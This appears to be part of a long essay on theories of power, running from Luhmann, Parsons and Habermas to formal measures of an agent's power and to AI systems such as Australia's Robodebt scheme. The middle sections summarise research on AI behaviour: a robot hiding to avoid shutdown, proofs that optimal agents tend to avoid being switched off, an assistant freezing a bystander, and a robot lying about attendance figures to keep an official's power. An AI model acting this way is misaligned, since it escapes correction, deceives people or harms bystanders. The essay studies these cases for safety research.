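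In 1964 the six members of the governing board of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a majority required 58. The lawyer John Banzhaf pointed out the next year that any two of the three largest members could pass a measure, and that no measure could pass without two of them. The member with 21 votes could therefore never change the result. Banzhaf's calculation showed that the number of votes had been a bad substitute for power. In 1967 New York's highest court ruled that counties using weighted votes had to match each member's chance of casting the deciding vote to the population he represented.

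Banzhaf's measure supports Luhmann in one respect, because it became another substitute. It covers only formal votes and leaves out persuasion, friendship and threats. But the judges' response counts against him, because they didn't ignore the measure and they used it to repair the system of weighted votes rather than abandon that system.

A published measure could also change what it measures. If the payroll expert learns that the employer has only a 10 percent chance of dismissing her, she stays home on Saturday, and the employer's power over her is gone. An employer who reads the same report may decide to make an example of her. This makes power difficult to measure, but perhaps not impossible, because a scientist could try to allow for people's reactions. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster can in principle allow for voters' reactions to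 an election forecast, as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the vote.

People may even want a common measure as a substitute. Guzzini describes how the political scientist Daniel Frei urged his colleagues in 1969 to help politicians agree on a measure of power, hoping this would make Cold War diplomacy more stable. Both sides only had to accept the measure, even if it was wrong, to avoid having to fight to find out who was stronger.

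## Power in Luhmann's later theory of politics

In 1975 Luhmann thought that power could arise wherever people communicate, because people who deal with each other can harm each other and take this into account. In a passage of *Macht* that Guzzini translates, he denied that truth matters only in science or that power matters only in politics. On this view, a landlord, a playground bully and a finance minister could all have power in much the same sense.

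In his later work, Luhmann described modern society as a set of function systems, such as politics, law and the economy, each a society-wide network of communication with one task. He made power the medium of politics. In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft*, Luhmann (2000) called power the quintessence of politics and argued that no political system could survive without any power.

### Systems that produce their own parts

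The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s to describe living cells. A cell takes in food and oxygen from outside, but it builds its own membranes and enzymes with the help of those it already has. Luhmann borrowed the word for social systems that produce their own elements from those they already have.

In this theory, society consists of communications. For example, a shopkeeper writes to complain about his tax bill, the tax office replies, and he appeals. Each letter makes sense only because of the letters before it and those that may follow. The shopkeeper has to be alive and able to write, but his body and his thoughts are not communications, so Luhmann placed them in society's environment.

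Function systems are autopoietic too, and they respond to outside events only in their own terms, which Luhmann called operative closure. If a river floods a town, courts ask whether anyone acted unlawfully, insurers ask what it will cost, and politicians ask who will be blamed. Thornhill, in *Systems theory and legal theory*, warns against cruder accounts in which closed systems can't learn. A government can notice that a policy keeps failing and change it, but advice from an economist or a moral philosopher has to become a political issue before the government can respond to it.

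For Luhmann, the task of politics is to keep the capacity for collectively binding decisions available. A decision is binding if later decisions start from it instead of reopening it, even if it was unwise. It is collective if it also binds the people who made it, so a minister who lowers the speed limit can be fined for breaking it. The capacity also has to exist when nobody is using it. A family can take out a thirty-year mortgage because it expects that a government will still be able to make and enforce laws in thirty years. Luhmann credited Parsons with connecting effectiveness and bindingness, but left collective goals out of his own definition. He thought phrases like "care for the common good" were too general to serve as a criterion.

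In 2000 Luhmann still held that power can form in almost any social system that lasts for a while. But a landlord's power over a tenant depends on the tenant wanting to stay, and it ends when she moves out. Only a political system lets people attach power to offices and use it for one purpose after another. Luhmann's view therefore changed less after 1975 than it first appears, though he now thought that only politics was built around power.

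He also argued that other systems benefit when the state takes charge of violence. If a customer falls behind on payments for a refrigerator, the shop doesn't send armed men to take it back, and competitors don't blow up the shopfront. Businesses can rely on money and contracts because they can leave force to the police and the courts.

### Superior and inferior, government and opposition

In Luhmann's theory, a code is a distinction with two values. The basic code of power is superior and inferior. According to the entry *Political System (Politisches System)* in the glossary *Unlocking Luhmann*, this corresponds to the distinction between people who hold public office and those subject to their decisions. The superiority belongs to the office, so an official who treats it as a personal possession is corrupt.

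This code gives inferiors no orderly way to become superiors, so democracies add a second code, government and opposition. On 1 October 1982, the West German parliament voted to replace Chancellor Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl, the leader of the opposition. The transfer was peaceful, and most of the civil servants who had worked for Schmidt stayed on under Kohl.

Luhmann defined democracy by this division at the top, not by the people's rule over themselves. His definition is minimal, but it excludes some states that hold elections. East Germany had several parties, but they all ran on a single list with seats allotted in advance, so voters had no opposition to put in the government's place. According to Unlocking Luhmann, people in such a state refer to an organization, such as a single party, where they would otherwise refer to the code.

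An opposition also changes what counts as a decision. If a government leaves the speed limit alone, the opposition can accuse it of choosing to let people die on the roads. Luhmann thought this made it almost routine to present whatever happens in politics as somebody's decision, including a decision not to decide yet.

The code doesn't determine what either side should propose. Parties have often used the distinction between progressive and conservative to decide this, but Luhmann thought it couldn't keep up with social change. Progressives who have governed for a while defend what they did, and conservatives who want to replace them propose reforms. He thought the choice between expanding and restricting the welfare state had become a better guide.

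### The official circuit and the counter-circuit

Parsons's circuits connected the polity with the rest of society, but Luhmann put the main circuit inside the political system, which he divided into politics, administration and the public. Politics here means parties, parliament and ministers, and the public means people only in their roles as voters, taxpayers and applicants. Luhmann preferred the term "political system" to "state" partly because the older German theory of the state had neglected parties, social movements and independent media (Wansleben 2016, *„Ghost in the Machine“ Der Staat in Luhmanns Theorie politischer Systeme*).

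In *Political Theory in the Welfare State*, first published in German in 1981, Luhmann argued that power runs around this circuit in both directions.

| | Official circuit | Counter-circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Public and politics | Voters elect politicians | Parties shape what voters choose between |
| Politics and administration | Politicians set the premises for officials' decisions | Officials draft laws for politicians |
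| Administration and public | Officials decide and the public obeys | Clients press officials, alone or through interest groups |

The bill that brought the poll tax to England and Wales went through both circuits of power. The official circuit began with the election of June 1987, when the Conservatives promised to replace the local property tax with a flat charge on nearly every adult. They won, and Parliament passed the bill in July 1988. Councils drew up registers and, in the spring of 1990, sent out demands that people had to pay.

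The counter-circuit had started earlier, in late 1984, when a small team of ministers, civil servants and outside advisers at the Department of the Environment began to work out a new system. The team presented its ideas to Margaret Thatcher in March 1985. Meanwhile, Scottish householders' complaints about steep rises in the property tax after a revaluation made ministers keener to abolish it. By 1987 the Conservatives were asking voters to approve an existing plan as part of a manifesto with many other promises, so a voter who liked the party's defence policy but disliked the new tax could not vote on them separately.

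Luhmann thought that the official circuit prevails in open conflicts because it rests on legal authority, but that the counter-circuit usually prevails day to day because everyone has too much to do. For example, a minister may reject any draft but can't write them all. Thornhill points out that, for Luhmann, legislation can come from planning departments and from talks between the government and trade unions, as well as from elected parliaments.

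Luhmann later said that superiors have power and subordinates have authority, a distinction that helps to explain the counter-circuit. Subordinates get their authority from what the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption, which happens when people pass on their conclusions without the evidence behind them. For example, an official who compares a dozen possible taxes and recommends two has ruled out ten before the minister starts reading. Luhmann added that when computers are involved, people often can't tell where uncertainty absorption has happened, or even whether it happened inside the organization.

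Much of the counter-circuit is not power by Luhmann's own definition, because an official who drafts a bill needn't threaten anybody. The two circuits still describe well how decisions come about, but they don't carry the same thing in opposite directions.

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas used the two circuits as a test of legitimacy. He argued that binding decisions should begin with influence from the periphery, where citizens and their associations discuss their problems. This influence should then pass through elections, parliaments and courts, which he compared to sluices, before it reaches the administration. Habermas accepted that government usually works differently, with officials preparing laws and clients pressing officials. He thought this was tolerable as long as citizens could interrupt the routine on important matters.

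The poll tax passed this test, but late. Millions of people paid late or not at all, and a demonstration in London in March 1990 ended in a riot. Thatcher resigned that November, partly because of the tax, and a new property-based tax replaced it in 1993. Habermas could describe this as the public interrupting the routine, while Luhmann could say that the government gave way once the tax endangered its majority, so the protest worked through the code of government and opposition. Both descriptions fit, but only Habermas's account gives a reason to think the government ought to have listened sooner.

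### Relying too much or too little on trust

Luhmann kept Parsons's terms "inflation" and "deflation" but disagreed with him about what backs power. He wrote that consensus does not back power the way gold in a central bank backs money. For power to work, people have to know that the power-holder can threaten them, even if they don't agree that he should.

In Luhmann's version, inflation means relying too much on people's readiness to accept a medium, and deflation means relying on it too little. The poll tax is a case of inflation, because the government expected people to accept a tax that charged rich and poor in the same area the same amount, apart from rebates for people on low incomes. Councils could take individuals to court for refusing to pay, but they struggled when so many refused at once.

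Luhmann saw a tendency towards deflation in neocorporatism, the view that the state is one organization among others and has to negotiate with them. He thought this view made too little use of what a political system can do. He also thought that critics who blame social problems on "state failure" encouraged the opposite mistake, because they expected more of political power than it could deliver. A government that the public still trusts may therefore cause deflation in Luhmann's sense by bargaining over things that people would have accepted as an order, whereas in Parsons's version deflation follows a loss of trust.

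Luhmann admitted that only later communication shows whether there was too much reliance on power or too little, so his concepts are better for explaining a failure than for predicting one. He also admitted that both can occur at once on different subjects. In 1990, for example, the British government had great trouble with the poll tax while it collected income tax as usual.

Habermas describes everyday life as resting on shared convictions. Luhmann replied that it also contains silent disagreement and many matters that nobody has made up their mind about. A government can consult people beforehand, but it finds out what they will put up with only by risking a refusal. Luhmann thought politicians therefore need courage and luck.

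### Power and responsibility

Guzzini divides Luhmann's work on power into three phases, though he concedes that calling the second a phase may be an exaggeration. At first, Luhmann combined Parsons's functionalism with American research on how people influence each other through sanctions. He then put more weight on how people attribute power in communication, so that believing someone is powerful can help make them powerful. Finally, autopoiesis led him to tie power to politics.

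Guzzini prefers the second phase and thinks two of Luhmann's later decisions together made power unimportant. Luhmann tied power to politics and denied that politics stands above the other function systems. Power could still have mattered to all of society through politics if he had placed politics above the other systems. If he had instead made only the second decision, without tying power to politics, he might have found power everywhere, as the French philosopher Michel Foucault did.

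This matters for responsibility. Guzzini draws on Lukes and the political theorist William Connolly, who argued that to attribute power to people is to ask them to justify what they do with it. Suppose a company closes the only factory in a town. The directors owe the town an explanation if the closure is an exercise of power, but nobody does if it is just the economy adapting. Guzzini compares Luhmann's position to Thatcher's claim that "there is no alternative", because Luhmann presents the existing division between politics and the economy as necessary.

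He thinks the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offers a better model. Bourdieu also divided society into fields with their own rules, but in his model people can bring money, connections or education from one field into another. A rich man can't buy a reputation as a painter, but his purchases may affect which painters get one. The model therefore allows for a hierarchy across society even though no single field controls the others.

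*Die Politik der Gesellschaft* answers part of this criticism. Luhmann discusses employers' power at some length, including both the threat of dismissal and the power to decide who gets promoted. He thought the law could regulate dismissals but could largely not regulate promotions. If employees had a legal right to senior posts, the law would become responsible for whether the organization succeeded. Luhmann called such power "nonpoliticizable".

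That word goes too far, and it supports Guzzini's complaint about the limits Luhmann set on politics. In 2003 Norway passed a law requiring women and men each to hold about 40 percent of board seats in public limited companies. The law changed who held power in those companies, although it gave no particular woman a right to a seat, so Luhmann's point about legal rights stands.

Luhmann also questioned the status quo, asking whether society could bear to depend on swings in financial markets, or to have politicians decide whether to use nuclear weapons without consulting it. He thought evolution would settle such questions and theory could not. The charge of complacency is therefore unfair, but Guzzini is right that Luhmann gives little idea of who might act on these dangers.

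### Power without threats

The Danish sociologist Christian Borch raised a different objection in *Systemic Power* (2005), that power need not rest on negative sanctions. He drew on Foucault's view that power also shapes what people are able to do and want to do. A school can teach children to sit still, watch the clock and compare their marks, and years later they may do the same in an office without anyone threatening them. Foucault's account would treat all of this training as a considerable exercise of power, while Luhmann's would include only the parts that relied on an avoidance alternative, such as detention.

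Luhmann could reply that he had other names for such effects. Uncertainty absorption, as he described it in 2000, includes choosing how to define a situation or classify a problem, and it doesn't depend on a specific demand. A teacher who calls a child "gifted" or "slow" influences what the child's parents and later teachers do. Luhmann didn't call this kind of influence power, because it involves no demand that someone might refuse.

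That is a fair defence of his terminology, since using one word for both a prison sentence and a school report makes it hard to explain how they differ. Borch's objection is stronger on the question of what to study. A researcher who looks for power only in threats could spend a year in a school and record a few detentions, but miss most of what made the pupils obey.

### What happens to people

In their introduction to Luhmann's *Trust and Power*, Morgner and King say that social systems could not exist without people. They call it a fundamental misreading to object, as many readers have, that Luhmann's theory leaves people out. Luhmann's point was that what people say gets its social meaning from the communications that follow, whatever the speaker meant.

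An event in East Berlin on 9 November 1989 is a good example of this. Günter Schabowski, a spokesman for the ruling party, read out new travel rules at a press conference. The government had meant the rules to take effect the next day and to require people to apply for permission. When a journalist asked when they would come into force, Schabowski, who had not been properly briefed, said that as far as he knew, they took effect immediately. News programmes then reported that the border was open, and thousands of people went to the crossings to see, regardless of what he had intended.

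Thornhill's reading of Luhmann is harder to reconcile with the defence. He says Luhmann traced the main errors of social theory to starting from human beings and their needs. On this reading, modern law and politics become legitimate as they stop appealing to human nature. So Luhmann did oppose humanism as a way of explaining society, even if Morgner and King are right that he never thought society could do without people.

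Luhmann's theory leaves room for holding individuals responsible. He thought that nobody can see fully into another person's mind, or even their own, so intentions are always attributed by observers. Courts, voters and newspapers make such attributions all the time. But the theory explains less about why a person acts one way when they could have acted another.

Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing on the night of 9 November, had no order to let everyone through. He telephoned his superiors repeatedly but got no clear answer. At about half past eleven, with a huge crowd at the barrier, he told his men to open it. Luhmann had noted that small events can bring down a seemingly strong power once it becomes clear that the power-holder can't or won't respond to a challenge. This explains why Jäger's decision had such large consequences, but we would have to look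 at Jäger himself to explain why he opened the barrier instead of ordering his men to shoot.

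## Measures that assign power to an agent

On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger's unit had the same barrier and weapons as the night before, but much less power. In Luhmann's theory, the difference lies in what the officers and the crowd expected of each other. Computer scientists have developed measures that would instead give Jäger a number for each night, and the number for 9 November would be lower.

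These measures are agent-indexed, meaning that each one assigns an amount of power to a specified agent in a specified environment. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Dahl thought there was no valid way to put different kinds of power on one scale. The measures avoid this problem by ignoring the agent's goals or by averaging over many goals it might have.

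### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for a quantity that could guide any animal, whatever it eats and wherever it lives. A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank all have more options than their neighbours. But counting possible actions isn't enough, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They therefore borrowed from information theory, which describes how much a received signal reveals about the signal somebody sent. Here the agent's actions are the signal sent, and its own later observations are the signal received:

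E = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

In this formula, a is a sequence of n actions and s is what the agent observes n steps later. The term p(s|a) is the probability of observing s after a, p(a) is the probability that the agent picks a, and p(s) is the resulting overall probability of s. The sum over every pair of a and s is the information, in bits, that the observation carries about the actions. "Max" means using the p(a) that makes this sum largest, and engineers call the largest value the channel capacity.

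If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. A passenger in a lift that serves eight floors has an empowerment of log₂(8) = 3 bits. If every button leads to the ground floor, the passenger has zero bits regardless of the number of buttons.

The p(a) in the formula is used only to calculate empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that it differs from the probabilities with which an empowerment-seeking agent chooses its actions. The passenger's empowerment is 3 bits even if she goes home to the fourth floor every night, although she would have to press all eight buttons equally often to convey 3 bits.

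Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire, a neurosurgeon might notice, but the ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result. An effect does not have to be useful to count. An animal that can produce and see a flash in the dark gains empowerment even if the flash does nothing else for it.

### Attainable utility

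Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from a practical problem. Many robots learn by trying to maximize a reward, a score that their designers specify, and designers make mistakes. A factory robot that gets points only for fetching parts may break an expensive machine on the way. Correcting the score afterwards doesn't mend the machine. Their solution was to penalize actions that greatly change how well the robot could pursue other goals:

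PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. The designers supply a list of auxiliary goals, numbered i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for goal i, the total reward the robot could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting less than earlier ones. Breaking a machine that makes three kinds of widget lowers the attainable utility of three goals. The robot then maximizes

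R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for its main task and λ sets how cautious it should be. SCALE is typically the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The vertical bars mean that the robot is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains matters when, for example, the robot is about to be switched off. Hiding would make it better able to pursue almost every goal, and if only losses were penalized, it could hide without penalty.

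Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. In one, the robot had to reach its destination without pushing a crate into a corner where the crate would get stuck. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The version that learned only by trial and error still failed a test with an off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the penalty to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts λ while the system runs to control how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

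### POWER

The penalty measures a change in what an agent can do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used attainable utility to measure the ability itself, which they wrote in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is now a reward function drawn at random from a distribution of possible goals, and E is the average over these draws. V\* is the total reward of an agent that starts in situation s and pursues R perfectly. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so that a γ close to 1 doesn't by itself produce a very large score.

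Suppose an agent can move to any of k places and stay there for good, and each place has a random reward between 0 and 1. Its POWER is then the average of the highest of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1), or 0.8 with four places. An agent that has been switched off has only one place available, so k is 1 and its POWER is 0.5.

Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being switched off. In one example, Pac-Man faces a ghost on the left. When the game's usual score is replaced with arbitrary reward functions, most of them still make it better to go right, because Pac-Man has more options if he survives. The proofs concern agents that act optimally and see their whole environment.

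Assuming that an agent acts perfectly can overstate its power. Some choice of numbers would win you the lottery, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore also defined a version of POWER that uses the best strategy the agent knows. POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER.

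| What the user must supply | Empowerment | Attainable utility penalty | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Sequences of n actions | Single actions, including doing nothing | All the agent's possible strategies |
| Time horizon | n steps | A discount rate | A discount rate |
| Model of the environment | Chance of each observation after each sequence | Attainable utilities, which the agent can learn by trial and error | Chance of each next situation after each action |
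| Goals | None | A list of auxiliary rewards | A distribution of rewards |

The user also has to specify the agent, and everyone else becomes part of the environment. Klyubin and colleagues used one variable for the agent's sensors, one for its means of acting and one for the rest of the system. For a tax official, that last variable would include the weather, the computers, the other officials and every taxpayer.

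### An office in which people watch each other

In a hypothetical office with a staff of 100, each morning every employee either complies with the official in charge or refuses to work. She issues one of four orders, and a lottery picks the employee who must carry it out. If that employee has refused to work, nothing gets done, and the official can see this.

Let p be the share of staff who comply. When someone carries out an order, the result shows which of the four orders she gave, and that is log₂(4) = 2 bits of information. Inaction provides no information because it is equally likely after any order. Her empowerment is therefore p × log₂(4) = 2p bits.

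Twenty of the staff always comply. The other 80 comply only if at least 60 people complied the day before, perhaps because they don't want to be among the few who do all the work. If everyone complies on Monday, everyone complies every day after that, and she has 2 bits each day.

| Staff who comply today | Empowerment | Expected value of a goal worth 10 | POWER | Staff who comply tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
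| 100 | 2 bits | 10 | 0.80 | 100 |
| 60 | 1.2 bits | 6 | 0.68 | 100 |
| 59 | 1.18 bits | 5.9 | 0.68 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.4 bits | 2 | 0.56 | 20 |

Suppose a snowstorm keeps 41 people at home on Wednesday, so that only 59 comply. On Thursday the eighty refuse, and compliance falls to 20 and stays there. Her empowerment is now 0.4 bits. If getting one particular order carried out is worth 10 to her, its expected value has fallen from 10 to 2. If the storm had kept only 40 people at home, her empowerment would have returned to 2 bits on Thursday.

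The POWER column assumes that each of the five possible outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1 and is permanent. POWER falls less steeply than empowerment because even an official whom nobody obeys gets 0.5 on average by luck. The attainable utility penalty also reflects the danger. Suppose she considers cancelling everyone's holidays, which would make 41 people walk out today, and the only auxiliary goal is to get that one order carried out tomorrow. The penalty is then |2 − 10| = 8.

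All three measures record the loss correctly, but they take its cause, which is what the eighty expect of their colleagues, as given. On the day of the storm, her empowerment is almost the same whether 60 or 59 staff comply, and only the eighty's rule explains why the next day is so different. Whoever builds the model has to know that rule already, because a model based on last year's attendance would give her 2 bits on the morning after the storm.

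The numbers also don't measure how fragile her position is. If the eighty needed only 30 others to have complied, she would still have 2 bits on an ordinary day, and a forecast that left out snowstorms would be the same for both offices. Parsons's account of power deflation is about this kind of rule, under which people comply only if enough others have, as is Luhmann's account of why people obey as long as they expect a power-holder to be able to respond to a challenge.

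### Other agents with choices of their own

*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* showed that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict. Simulated agents that maximized their empowerment therefore kept out of each other's way, although they weren't programmed to avoid collisions. This is a simple version of double contingency, in which each agent's control depends on how well it can predict the others.

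In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, extended POWER to games with several players. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players divide a fixed total payoff. It also reports a partial result that POWER need not be scarce when all players receive the same payoff. These results support Parsons's objection to the zero-sum assumption, because whether power is scarce depends on the game.

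*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closer to Dahl by measuring one agent's power over another. This power is how much the first agent could reduce the second's reward by acting as harmfully as possible for one step. If all the first agent's actions are equally bad for the second, it has no power over the second, since the harm was unavoidable. The measure captures the first agent's capacity to harm the second, but not whether the second obeys because of it.

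In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) let the agents' choices depend on each other. They treat each agent's actions as a signal sent to its own future state, and the other agents' actions as noise in that signal. The calculation adjusts each agent's mix of possible actions in turn until the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only its own mix.

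They tried the method on two pendulums joined by a tendon. When one was much stronger, it came to dominate the other, but pendulums of similar strength cooperated. They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that would normally all end up heading the same way. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two bands moving in opposite directions.

Hierarchy and division can arise among agents that care only about their own influence. But the agents respond to each other only in limited ways. Each agent chooses its next move assuming that all the others do nothing at that moment. The calculation also cannot represent someone who refuses to work because too few people turned up yesterday.

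### Helping one person at another's expense

Much of the recent work concerns AI systems that try to increase a person's power instead of their own. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, asked what happens to people nearby. They defined the harm to a bystander as

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over a whole episode, with later steps counting less. "Trained" refers to an assistant that has learned to help its user, and "reference" to one that acts at random. D is positive if the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less influence. They measured the information that people's actual behaviour carries, not the maximum it could carry, because the maximum is hard to compute.

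The experiment used 400 small, generated grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that could block the way. In one version the assistant tried to raise the user's empowerment, and in the other it tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of worlds in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
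|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants were not always worse for bystanders, but the assistant's objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander. Assistants also caused some harm by doing nothing. In one world, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goal never appeared there.

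They also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 worlds where the ordinary empowerment-raising assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

The bystanders in these experiments plan a route to their goal and never learn from being blocked. Yang and colleagues say they kept these responses fixed and leave adaptive bystanders to later work. An office worker who could never book a meeting room because of a colleague's scheduling assistant would complain or start booking months ahead. The results show how an assistant can take away someone's options, but not how people would respond once they noticed.

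### Measuring the power to attain goals

The most detailed attempt to include people's expectations comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They wanted a robot to increase human power without guessing what any particular person wants. In the newer version of their theory, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

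I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals g that the person might have. C(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals that the person can attain reliably, and they suggest setting it to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

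To combine the power of many people, they use a formula that gives extra weight to those with the least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the total favours those with less power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, no gain for the other can offset the loss.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, worked out how this kind of power relates to empowerment. They proved a chain of inequalities:

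B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

The symbols have new meanings here. G is the person's goal, A is the person's actions, and ξ is the course of events. B is a lower bound that rises with the person's power to attain goals. The next term measures how much the course of events reveals about the goal, and the one after that measures how much information flows from the actions into the course of events. E is empowerment. A person who can reliably attain many different goals must therefore have a good deal of empowerment.

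The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the office staff consistently misread the official's orders, so that the first order gets her what the second should have, the second gets her what the third should have, and so on. If everyone complies, each order still produces a different result, so she still has 2 bits of empowerment. But unless she notices the mix-up, she never gets what she wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated random environments that excluded such extreme cases, and the measures still agreed on which situation was best only about half the time.

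### Expectations as part of the model

To calculate C(g), Heitzig and Potham need a model of how people behave. In the 2025 version, each person acts partly from habit and partly from imperfect calculation, and has fixed beliefs about what other people will do. Each person also assumes that the robot will do the worst thing its commitments allow. This gives the robot a reason to make commitments, for instance by labelling its buttons and then doing what the labels say.

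People make more mistakes when they face long menus, so the robot should limit the options it offers, whereas a robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably a person picks the best option. With β and ζ both equal to 2, that is about six. If a patient person makes a mistake one time in ten, the robot should ask for confirmation once before it obeys.

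In a small 2025 simulation, a locked door separated a human from most of a grid. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since the simulation involved one human and no one else whose cooperation mattered.

The 2026 version takes the whole model of human behaviour as given. People can't see the robot's plans, but they can respond to its past actions, because those actions help determine their situation. The eighty staff can be described this way by including yesterday's attendance in the situation and their rule in the behaviour model. A robot that looked ahead would then predict that cancelling everyone's holidays could deprive the official of most of her power.

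But the robot might also protect her power by deceiving people. Both papers acknowledge that it could give people false beliefs about each other when true ones would make them less able to attain their goals. After the snowstorm, for example, a robot that compiled the attendance figures could report 60 people instead of 59. Everyone would then come to work on Thursday, and the official would have 2 bits instead of 0.4.

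Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what its model predicts. That would discourage many lies, but perhaps not this one. After reading the false figure for Wednesday, the staff would expect their colleagues to comply on Thursday, and the lie would have made that expectation true.

A truthful robot has a related difficulty, because announcing on Wednesday evening that only 20 people will comply the next day may help make that happen. Heitzig and Potham note that predictions used for decisions will sometimes affect what they predict. Luhmann expected a true measure of power to affect what it measured in much the same way.

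These extensions partly remove the limitation, because a measure can now account for people who respond to each other and to a robot's actions, provided somebody has described how they respond. None of this work explains how the eighty came to need sixty compliant colleagues, or whether a good speech from the official could lower that number to thirty. Heitzig and Potham also leave for later study how much one person can affect what others can achieve. In the office, that would include the power of the eighty over the official, who would lose four-fifths of her empowerment if they all stayed at home.

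## What AI systems do when they take part in the exercise of power

Anyone using a measure such as empowerment first has to decide whose power to measure. That is hard when a law, an official and a computer all contribute to the same demand. It helps to look at whether the computer issues demands that people have to obey, persuades people, takes away their option to refuse, or prepares decisions that somebody else signs.

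| What the system does | Example | Parsons | Luhmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues binding demands | A computer sends out debt notices | Power, if people accept the demand as legitimate | Power, whether lawful or unlawful |
| Persuades | A chatbot argues for a policy | Influence | Not power, because refusing has no penalty |
| Removes the option to refuse | A payment card won't buy alcohol | Compulsion | Compulsion, where power ends |
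| Prepares decisions | A model lists contracts to cancel | Influence over officials | Uncertainty absorption |

### Debt notices from a computer

In 2016 the Australian government automated its search for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic rather than AI. A computer compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with their yearly income in the tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't send better evidence, the computer spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

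A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose her job, claim benefits for the other half, and report everything correctly. Averaging would spread her A$13,000 over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. She would get a bill unless she could find her old payslips or bank statements.

The agency went from checking about 20,000 cases a year to starting about 20,000 a week. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

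These demands were binding because Australian law let the agency recover overpaid benefits and most recipients assumed that the agency was applying the law, not because a computer issued them. A fraudster could have sent identical letters with the same software, and nobody would have owed anything. The computer let the agency make about fifty times as many demands on the strength of the same public trust, without a matching increase in the staff who could check them, which Parsons would have recognized as power inflation.

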